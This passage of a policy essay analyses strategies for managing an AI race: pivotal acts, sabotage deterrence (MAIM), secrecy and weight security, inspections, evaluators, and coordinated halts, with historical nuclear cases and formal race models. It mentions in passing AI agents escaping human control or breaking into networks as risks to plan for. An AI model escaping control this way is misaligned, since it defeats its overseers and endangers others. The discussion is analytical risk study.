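Critch then rejects the usual argument for such a plan. Its premises are that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that, if the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version. Critch accepts both, except that he thinks the world, not one group, would be letting the projects continue. But he denies that the first group must therefore shut them down itself. He argues that before the group could do so, it would probably have other surprising capabilities to show to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate everyone.

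He does think humanity should develop ways to shut down AI hardware by force in an emergency, such as an AI escaping human control, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to do it. In his follow-up essay, he proposes a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change.

Yudkowsky replied that the shared version is just as forceful. Critch's example was a worldwide defense network that would detect rogue AI and shut down the equipment running it. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer.

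He is right that any lasting ban needs enforcement, but who enforces it still matters. If most governments have agreed to a ban, fewer will rebuild in secret or retaliate, which makes two of the four requirements easier to meet. Another reply to Critch describes a trade-off in which a group with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. A leader with only a partial technical advantage therefore needs allies, and planning to act alone makes them harder to find.

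Other replies question the link between pivotal acts and attack. One commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* would prefer to use AI to create detailed simulations of human brains, then run thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers. This plan attacks nobody, but a rival government might act against it before finding out what the copies were working on. A contributor to the forum discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific* would drop the term because it encourages people to look for heroic acts, and complex systems seldom become safer that way.

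No company has tested Critch's predictions about how people would behave. They are most convincing for a private company that would have to hide its plan for years, and less convincing for a government whose rivals already assume it has contingency plans. They also don't settle what a leader should do if it unexpectedly gains a decisive advantage.

### Threatening sabotage, or preparing to withstand it

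Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to deter anyone from seeking dominance. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. They compare this to nuclear deterrence and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states warn clearly what would provoke each level of response, build data centers far from cities, and be open enough about those data centers to prevent mistakes.

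Sabotaging rival projects is less demanding than a pivotal act, because the saboteur only has to set back one dangerous project at a time, not dominate everyone forever. But in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr reports several objections that he and two RAND colleagues raised. They argued that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argued that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, and that there is no obvious threshold at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack.

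The missing threshold matters because even fairly accurate analysts can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that over several years a government sees twenty alarming developments in a rival's AI program, one of which is a real bid for dominance. If its analysts recognize a real bid 90% of the time and mistake other developments for one 10% of the time, they will raise on average 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. About two-thirds of the attacks they recommend would be mistakes, and each could start a war.

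Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that if the United States and China play a simple game only once, both choose sabotage, although both would see more economic growth if they cooperated. Real governments have more reason to hold back than players in a one-time game because they could be punished later, as in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game.

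RAND researchers have also proposed two strategies that don't depend on threatening a rival's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop counters to AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

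Mazarr puts more weight on restraint. In his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and would back this up with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and broad preparation for cyberattacks and other emergencies. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which worked because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM relies on each side being ready to strike first.

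| Strategy | What discourages attack | Conditions that suit it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Fear that a bid for dominance will provoke sabotage | Dangerous projects are easy to identify and disrupt | A false alarm starts a war, or a fast project finishes first |
| Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | Little to gain from attacking a resilient country | Defenses can keep up with AI | AI improves faster than anyone can build defenses |
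| Resilient Equilibrium (Mazarr) | Mutual promises, backed by resilience | Progress is gradual and uneven | One side makes a sudden breakthrough |

Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through a thousand small steps and to arrive at different times in different fields. If so, no single moment justifies an attack, and his objections to MAIM are strong. If takeoff lasts only a few months, a country that promises not to interfere could let its rival gain a monopoly. But a fast takeoff also gives countries following MAIM the least time to tell a real bid for a monopoly from a false alarm. Resilience is useful at either speed, though a country has to start building it years ahead. Hardening data centers also weakens the mutual vulnerability that MAIM relies on.

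### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and some Americans wanted to use them before the Soviet Union had its own. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of striking an enemy that appeared to threaten the country with strategic air attack became widespread and influenced postwar planning. Supporters were often cryptic about the idea because it went against the American ideal of never striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. But Russell mostly argued for threatening war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy, and historians still dispute how far he meant to go.

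TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the main argument for a preventive war shortly after America's nuclear monopoly ended. The argument was that America's effective superiority would never be greater and would almost certainly shrink, even if America kept making more bombs than the Soviet Union. This was a reasonable prediction, but it did not settle whether the superiority was great enough to win.

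The American atomic monopoly probably wasn't a decisive advantage over the Soviet Union. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, and crews needed days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a military committee under Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet forces could still have advanced into Western Europe.

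The United States therefore had a monopoly without a decisive advantage. It could not be sure of finding every Soviet weapons laboratory, it would have had to occupy a vast country to prevent new ones, and its allies would have suffered the retaliation. The monopoly also gave it less influence than it had hoped. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, President Truman expected a great geopolitical advantage but didn't foresee how vehemently Stalin would react.

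American officials also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. This arsenal was far stronger than it had been during most of the monopoly, but the Soviet Union now had nuclear weapons too.

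A supporter of preventive war could say that waiting led to decades of nuclear danger and that the world was lucky to survive the Cuban missile crisis. One good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was small, so the Harmon estimates, which were available at the time, are a better argument for waiting. The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and held back. China tested a bomb in 1964 and has never used one in war. In both cases, people who wanted to attack seem to have underestimated the value of waiting.

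### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor at Osirak in Iraq before it began operating. The attack took less than two minutes, and Israel suffered no casualties. American officials later praised the attack for keeping nuclear weapons out of Saddam Hussein's hands before the 1991 Gulf War.

Reiter (2005) argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the strike delayed Iraq very little. The reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, French technicians worked there continuously, and France could have cut off the fuel. Shortly after the strike, the US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium there for one warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection.

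After the strike, Saddam released a leading nuclear physicist from prison and ordered him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the strike Reiter considers the best, argues that it forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult to finish by 1991. Reiter answers that Iraq hadn't solved the problems of designing a weapon by then either, so it would have had no bomb even without the strike. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses newer Iraqi sources and partly agrees with both. She concludes that the strike forced Iraq onto a slower route but also triggered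 a secret weapons program where none had existed, though Reiter thinks Iraq was already seeking a bomb in the 1970s. By Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade after the strike.

Israel disabled its target and avoided serious retaliation, but it could not keep Iraq's nuclear program disabled. A war, sanctions and intrusive inspections did that after 1991. The former American official Kenneth Pollack therefore defends the strike as having delayed Iraq just long enough. He may be right, but Israel could not have planned on the Gulf War. A leader that sets back a rival's AI project by a year needs its own plan for using that year, such as completing safety work or negotiating inspections.

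The policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that a strike can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. This problem may be worse with AI, because a leader judges its advantage partly from its rivals' published research, released models and visible data centers. If a strike drives their work into hiding, the leader no longer knows how far ahead it is or whether it has to strike again.

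### Doing nothing with a real decisive advantage

A leader can also be too cautious. In the first example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe was 80% after success, 50% after waiting and 10% after failure. If the leader has a 95% chance of success, acting gives a 76.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so waiting gives up 26.5 percentage points. If the chance of success is only 30%, acting gives 31%, which is 19 points worse than waiting. On these numbers, a rule against ever acting could do more harm than a rash attack.

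If reckless rivals reduce the value of waiting to 20, inaction gives up 56.5 points. Critch, who opposes planning for such an act, agrees that other projects would probably build something lethal if the world let them continue. An advantage can also expire. A leader that delays its decision until a rival can retaliate loses the option to act, as the United States did in 1949, if it ever had that option.

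Instead of attacking, a leader with a decisive advantage can offer rivals a share of the benefits and a guarantee of their safety in return for inspections and an end to dangerous projects. Rivals who know they can't win have good reason to accept, and an agreement leaves fewer people who want to rebuild in secret than an attack would. The leader can also give other governments a say in enforcement, which partly answers Critch's worry about one group deciding for everyone. If rivals refuse, the leader can still use force as long as its advantage lasts.

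The leader may find it hard to tell whether its advantage is decisive. The people best placed to judge often built the system, and they may overrate it or want to see it used. A government could ask a separate team to look for a rival project it has missed, a way for rivals to rebuild, a way for them to retaliate, and a way its own AI could fail. If the team finds a serious problem of any of these kinds, the advantage is partial, and the leader should use it to bargain while it lasts.

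## Secrecy and tight security that frighten rivals

Even if a leader decides not to attack its rivals, they could steal its models, speed up their own work or sabotage its data centers. A common response is to run the project like a weapons laboratory, with guarded buildings, vetted staff and no publications. But rivals may take this as a sign that the leader is close to a decisive advantage, and attack before it gets there.

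### Theft, concealment and attack

A project run this way guards its model weights against theft, hides its progress, and hardens its sites against attack. A government could adopt each of these protections separately, and each rests on a different assumption.

| Protection | Typical measures | What it assumes | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights | Few copies, few people with access, limits on data leaving the building | Rivals could use a stolen model and could not soon build their own | Rivals who can no longer copy may turn to sabotage |
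| Hiding progress | No publications, secret test results, unannounced models | Rivals would react worse to the truth than to their own guesses | Rivals imagine something worse than the truth |
| Hardening sites | Dispersed data centers, backup power, air and cyber defenses | Somebody might attack, and the defenses cover the likely targets | Rivals think the leader is preparing for a war it means to start |

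Even specialists sometimes group secrecy with other defenses. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Karl Mueller lists concealment and deception alongside hardening and spare capacity as ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. All of them make an attack harder, but a rival can see what a backup power plant is for and can't tell what a hidden research program is for.

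Guarding weights matters most if the lead is long, takeoff is fast and the rival has enough chips to use the weights it steals. Suppose the leader is a year ahead and takeoff lasts six months. Without theft, the rival begins its takeoff six months after the leader has finished. If it steals the weights just as the leader's takeoff begins, the two start together, and the one with more chips will probably finish first. In a ten-year takeoff with a three-month lead, a single theft saves the rival at most three months. A rival with permanent access to the leader's network is more dangerous, because it can steal every new model and keep up without paying to train its own.

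The Soviet atomic bomb shows why the thief's other resources matter. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test used a close copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union only a year or two, because it still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. A shortage of chips or electricity could hold back a thief of AI models in the same way. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects other states to stay close behind the United States by stealing from it, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to run what they steal. He cites RAND experts who found that leading AI companies were years away from reliably stopping a sophisticated state attacker.

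Guarding model weights achieves less where progress is slow. According to a Lawfare article, knowledge leaks so easily that a leader who speeds up often helps its competitors catch up.

Even good protection of model weights can alarm a rival. Mueller points out that China may be content to let the United States reach human-level AI first and then copy it. In that case, Beijing would want spies inside American laboratories and would have no reason to attack them. If American security became good enough to stop the copying, Beijing would lose that reason for restraint. A leading country that prevents theft may therefore need to offer rivals another way to share in the benefits.

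### How a rival interprets what it cannot see

War is so destructive that both sides would usually do better to agree in advance on a settlement that reflects their strength. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that governments have private information and reason to misrepresent it.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If the leader has a 70% chance of winning, it expects 60 from war and its rival expects 20, so both would prefer any deal that gives the leader between 60 and 80. But if the rival thinks the leader's chance is only 40%, it expects 50 from war and won't let the leader have more than 50, so no deal satisfies both. The leader could tell the rival it is stronger than it looks, but a weak leader would say the same, and real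 proof might show the rival how to defend itself.

Here secrecy causes war because the rival underestimates the leader. In AI the greater worry is that a rival will overestimate what the leader is about to gain. Fearon's other explanation for war then becomes relevant, that states may be unable to commit to a deal. Nothing forces a state with a decisive advantage to keep its earlier promises. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more dangerous.

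To continue the example, suppose the rival gets 30 under the present deal, 0 if the leader gains a decisive advantage, and 20 if it attacks now. If the rival puts the chance of the leader gaining that advantage at q, waiting is worth 30(1 − q), so attacking looks better once q is above one-third.

Suppose the rival sees a 20% chance that the leader is close to a decisive advantage, and then the leader's laboratories stop publishing. The rival thinks a leader that close would go silent 90% of the time, and that any other leader would do so 30% of the time for ordinary commercial reasons. Its estimate rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%, which is enough to make it attack. If ordinary leaders were silent 80% of the time, the silence would raise the estimate only to 22%. A rival therefore learns little from routine secrecy but can be very alarmed by a sudden change from openness to secrecy.

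Openness doesn't help a leader that is more likely to gain a decisive advantage than its rival believes. If the chance is 60%, proving it would give the rival a strong reason to attack. The leader then has an argument for hiding its progress, though it is betting that nobody finds out before the advantage is complete. If the chance is only 10%, secrecy gains the leader nothing and may start a war over an advantage it was unlikely to get.

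Fearon thinks rivals have less to fear than they suppose. In his 2025 paper for the collection, he argues that human-level AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear power, because the attacker could not test such a complex strike in advance and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and isolated networks. Mueller replies, in effect, that governments act on what they believe. He advises a leading state not to oversell its AI's military potential to a nervous rival, but admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it. Fear can also lead to dangerous steps short of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would probably encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions.

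Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before human-level AI, when nobody can tell how close anyone is to it. She recommends moving through this period quickly, and openly enough for other governments to follow progress. Her argument supports openness better than speed. A faster race shortens the period of doubt but leaves less time to check what a rival is doing. Brundage argues that it also makes companies cut corners on safety. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up alone may put itself at a disadvantage.

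### Flyorov and the silent journals

In 1940 American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission, largely at Leo Szilard's urging. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited the university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery he had helped make about fission. He found no response. The American journals had almost nothing on fission, and the leading specialists had stopped publishing on it. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

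He reasoned the same way as in the example above. He could infer so much from the silence because the same journals had been full of articles on fission two years earlier.

Moscow ordered uranium research to resume that September, but Flyorov's letter probably wasn't the main reason. Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941, and historians generally give their reports more weight. The case is good evidence that a capable outsider can detect a secret project from the absence of published research, but weaker evidence that this silence set off a race.

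American secrecy also did some good. Enrico Fermi's group found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite in 1941 and judged it unsuitable, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the Germans. But withholding one technical result revealed far less than removing a whole subject from the journals. An AI company can likewise keep a training method secret while telling the world roughly how capable its models are.

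### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments could ease the fear that secrecy causes by letting rivals inspect what they hide. They seldom do, even though agreeing to limit arms would save everyone money. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why. An arms agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but inspectors may also learn where the country is weak and how to attack it. The agreement is possible only if some level of inspection would expose cheating without exposing those weaknesses.

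Iraq destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 but obstructed United Nations inspectors for years afterwards. Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, and his government suspected, correctly, that American intelligence was using the inspections to spy on it. The obstruction helped convince American officials that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

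Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think the trade-off is especially severe for AI. Their paper in the collection places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because AI's civilian and military uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors who examine an advanced AI model and its training data might learn how a country plans to fight and what its companies sell, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

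They propose an "AI cartel" instead, in which leading states and companies agree to make military AI easy to recognize. Members might put hidden identifying marks in military systems or run those systems on separate hardware. This addresses Jervis's concern about telling offensive postures from defensive ones. It helps less in a fast takeoff, where rivals fear a general-purpose model that could be switched to military research next month.

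Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies most strongly to inspections that open up the model itself. Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring electricity use, which can show roughly how large a project is without revealing how its models work. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that breakthroughs will stay fairly visible because companies want to sell them. That assumption fails if a government takes over the leading laboratories or companies keep their best models for their own research.

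### Whether hidden models make restraint harder

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when companies could voluntarily slow down together, and what happens if they can hide their latest models.

In their model, two companies each choose how fast to improve their AI, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. Whenever the better AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means both companies advance at speed g. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's AI improves.

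Two companies can sustain pacing if each threatens to race when the other does. But if a new model stays hidden for a time L, one company can race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the paced speed as a fraction of full speed. Its rival then starts racing too, but never closes the gap because both are now moving at full speed. Longer secrecy therefore increases what a company can gain by cheating.

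How much delay the companies can tolerate depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race even without secrecy. If the risk is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing however long models stay hidden. Between those two values, pacing fails once the delay passes a certain length. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's equations to a simple case in which the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety, with g at 0.5, α at 2, β at 1 and a discount rate of 3.

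| Risk of disaster per unit of time | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

The units of time are arbitrary, so only the pattern is meaningful. When the risk rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, the companies can tolerate about seven times as much delay. Secrecy therefore matters most when both companies take the danger seriously but are not yet terrified. Openness also doesn't guarantee restraint, because it is a stable outcome for both companies to race, however short or long the delay.

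The model leaves out any risk from an AI before its developer releases it, which makes hidden AIs look safer than they are. An unreleased AI could still escape human control or help with dangerous research inside the company.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that a company that stops can never restart. If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Quick detection makes it safer to stop first, but it also makes it less risky to wait for the other company to stop. When each company is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, a small improvement in detection can rule out an early stop that would otherwise have been possible, and a larger improvement makes it possible again. So a modest increase in transparency could make matters worse.

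These results seem to conflict with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams that know more about one another take more risks. In that model, teams choose their precautions only once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind can take more risks but cannot propose that both slow down. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* keep choosing their speed, so each can slow down when the other does, and knowing whether a rival is keeping its word can make a truce possible.

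Knowing who is ahead does not always add to the danger. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart. This may be truer of companies than of states. A company that learns it is hopelessly behind can move into another business, but by Fearon's reasoning a state in that position might attack.

The United States and China can already compare their released models and know the gap is small. Hiding internal models therefore leaves in place the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe and adds the one that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Secrecy also hurts safety standards. Brundage notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did, and a company that can't see its rivals' safeguards may assume they are weak. *AI race*, a reference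 page on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that Armstrong and colleagues' result could do harm by encouraging secrecy that keeps rival teams from trusting one another.

### Guarding weights without hiding intentions

Most ways of protecting weights neither reveal a project's progress nor require hiding it. A developer can keep fewer copies, give fewer employees access to them and limit how much data leaves the building. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the network lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 200 days to copy them over the network. The developer can still publish the model's test results, the rough size of its training run and the safeguards it uses.

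Hardening can also be fairly reassuring to rivals. According to Mueller, most measures that help an AI industry survive an attack add little to a country's power to attack others. He also favors better methods of tracing covert attacks, which help any victim avoid blaming the wrong country. He warns that a rival will believe actions before words. A government that says it wants only safety won't reassure rivals if it builds offensive cyber forces around its laboratories.

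Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company and examine models before release. They could make a leader's progress visible without exposing its model weights. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and argue that such an evaluator shortens or removes the delay before rivals learn of a new capability. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of AI agents in use inside companies.

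An evaluator has this effect only if its findings reach the rivals. Reporting privately to the company may improve safety there, but it leaves competitors just as uncertain. The evaluator could publish whether a model has passed an agreed level of capability without revealing how the company built it. Its staff and computers would need protection, since spies could try to steal the company's secrets through them. Rivals also have to believe the reports, and Beijing has little reason to trust an American nonprofit working at an American company's invitation. Evaluators from several countries might be more convincing, but American companies would hesitate to let Chinese experts near their best models, for the reason Coe and Vaynman give.

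So far this rests mostly on promises. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators across the industry and committed his company to them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. On September 29, six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. An auditor who visits occasionally also leaves a longer delay than an evaluator who is there every day.

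Governments have begun to address a different part of the problem. Axios reported that on September 25, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with regular talks it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The next exchange is due by November.

An incident channel is most useful when an accident looks like an attack, such as when an AI agent escapes from an American company and breaks into a Chinese network. Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened and help stop the agent without revealing anything about how it works. President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow in this way in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. He told the Soviet leadership that the American aircraft heading for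 the area were going to help the ship.

A channel for handling incidents works only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even a working channel would not show either government how far the other's projects have come, and by Fearon's argument, each has reason to doubt what the other says about its progress. To make such claims believable, the two governments could agree to announce very large training runs in advance. Each could then check the other's announcements against chip purchases and electricity use, which it can partly observe from outside.

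## Halting when a responsible leader could have reduced the risk

If two governments could check each other's largest training runs, they could also agree to stop those runs. In the earlier worked example, a halt did best when the lead was short, takeoff was fast and attackers had the advantage. When a responsible leader had a long lead, halting gave up 20 percentage points.

### Halts and slowdowns

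In a unilateral halt, one company or country stops building more capable models while its rivals continue. In a coordinated halt, every developer near the frontier stops, so there needs to be some way to detect cheating. In a slowdown, one or all developers keep increasing capability, but more gradually.

People often use "pause" and "slowdown" loosely. In July 2026, the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project published a plan called *AI 2040*. Semafor described it as a temporary pause in frontier research, while Axios' *First look* quoted the plan's own phrase, a "verified slowdown".

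AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes that the US government require AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for serving outside customers. The size of that minimum determines whether the rule causes a halt or a slowdown. A minimum of 100% would amount to a halt, because it would leave nothing for training. If the minimum were 70% and companies also had to use 25% for safety research that they publish, they would have 5% left for making models more capable.

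### What a leader needs to do better than a halt

A leader can do better than a halt only if three things are true:

- Its lead is longer than the safety work takes.
- It is willing to spend the lead on that work, even while rivals catch up.
- The alignment problem is solvable in that time.

In Bostrom's earlier example, an AI needs six months of safety work once it exists, and a leader a year ahead can do that work and still be first. If that leader halts for a year before building the AI, its rival catches up. The leader then has to skip the safety work or let the rival go ahead. The result may be worse than if it had never halted.

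If the safety work takes two years, a 12-month lead isn't enough either way, and only an agreement that also binds the rival can provide the time.

The time available for a halt can be longer than the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms, and a halt would give them less to learn from. A halt could even lengthen the lead if American companies used the time to stop rivals from stealing their models. But once the United States had used that year, it could not use it again for a later halt.

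### How much a month of delay is worth

Gan models the risk of losing control of AI during takeoff, and divides it into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both:

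Hazard per month = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard at the current capability level, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, speed is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Delay adds months of state hazard at each level, but it also lets researchers learn more before the next step. Delay therefore helps only if the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the extra exposure adds.

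The table shows what Gan's equations imply for a one-year pause by the whole industry. Capability and the chip supply stay constant during the pause. The second row rescales the hazards so that going at full speed still carries a 75% risk.

| | No pause | Pause at the start of takeoff | Pause halfway to the final capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge keeps growing | 75% | 40% | 67% |
| Safety knowledge does not grow | 75% | 76% | 87% |

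If researchers learn nothing during a pause, it only prolongs the danger. This does little harm at the start, when systems are fairly weak, but a lot halfway through, when the industry spends a year running dangerous systems without understanding them any better. A halt that also stopped safety research, or cut researchers off from the models they study, could therefore backfire. In the model, existing systems stay in use during a pause, so shutting them down as well would avoid some of the harm.

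The first row's apparent support for pausing early depends on how fast safety research advances. Gan assumes it advances at the same rate whether AI is weak or strong. The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for late in takeoff, when more capable AI systems can help with the research. On Gan's figures, research would have to go about four times as fast during the halfway pause as during the early one for the two pauses to do equally well. Someone who expects AI systems to speed up safety research by more than that should prefer a leader that keeps going now and slows down later.

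Gan calls the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard "the value of a month". Under a common rule that sets the same pace for everyone, companies would accept another month if it lowered the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company in a three-way race demands 8.3 points, because:

- a month's delay postpones its income, which accounts for 0.25 points;
- it ignores the danger that its own speed adds for the other two companies, which accounts for 0.5;
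- arriving later reduces its chance of commercial leadership, which accounts for 7.5.

In Gan's main case, the racing companies finish takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. The rule is close to a halt, since it cuts the share of computing power used to make AI more capable from 50% to 0.06%. Takeoff still finishes because the supply of chips doubles every six months.

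If the common rule can delay takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47%, a large improvement on 75%. A year is about as much time as the United States could gain by itself. But most of the possible reduction in risk requires a delay of several years, which is much longer than any present lead.

### How much Gan's results depend on his inputs

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to Gan's model, as is the 40% in the table above, which he uses to set how fast safety research reduces risk. All three come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose authors say they are highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. In that example, the 40% referred to a system of outside risk assessments, and Gan applied it to a one-year pause.

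He also assumes that racing companies use half their computing power to make AI more capable. He adjusts how much finishing early improves a company's chance of winning the market so that the companies choose to use half.

If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a benefit of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The rule stretches a 36-month full-speed takeoff to 84 months. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value Gan could assign to an early finish would lead companies to spend half their computing power this way, so his main case does not hold for the fastest takeoffs.

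Gan also counts danger only until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If AI is still dangerous after that, he understates the risk in every case.

### Why one company's restraint achieves little

In Gan's model, if one of the three racing companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the reduction when the rule binds all three, because the other two are still moving fast and a disaster at any company hurts everyone. If the other two didn't react at all, the chance would be about 61%, so most of the improvement comes from the slower company adding less risk itself.

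Even rivals' small reaction is uncertain. They cut their research share from 50% to 35%, but Gan's formulas show that if commercial leadership were worth less than he assumes, they could respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up. He also finds that the White House accord would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

These results are for companies that start level with each other, so they show that a unilateral halt achieves little when the lead is short, but not what a company a year ahead could achieve by slowing down.

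Gan finds that open publication could slow the race as much as the common rule. If every company published its discoveries about AI capabilities at once, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a company win the market. Each company's research would also move all the others forward, so the company would bear the full danger that its research added. For both reasons, each company would choose to slow down.

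This result holds only if companies publish all their research immediately. If they publish late, they regain a head start, and if they keep some research private, they regain a reason to race. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, which would also get the discoveries. The catastrophe he considers is a loss of control, so he doesn't count the harm attackers could do with published models.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

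Two states may be far from level. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, model a leader and a laggard that each choose once whether to pause or race. Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, while a state that pauses and still wins does so safely. There are four possible worlds:

- **Safe Harmony:** Both states pause, because catastrophe would cost far more than winning is worth.
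- **Preemption:** Both race, because each fears losing more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** Each prefers to pause if the other does and to race if the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.
- **Subversion:** The leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

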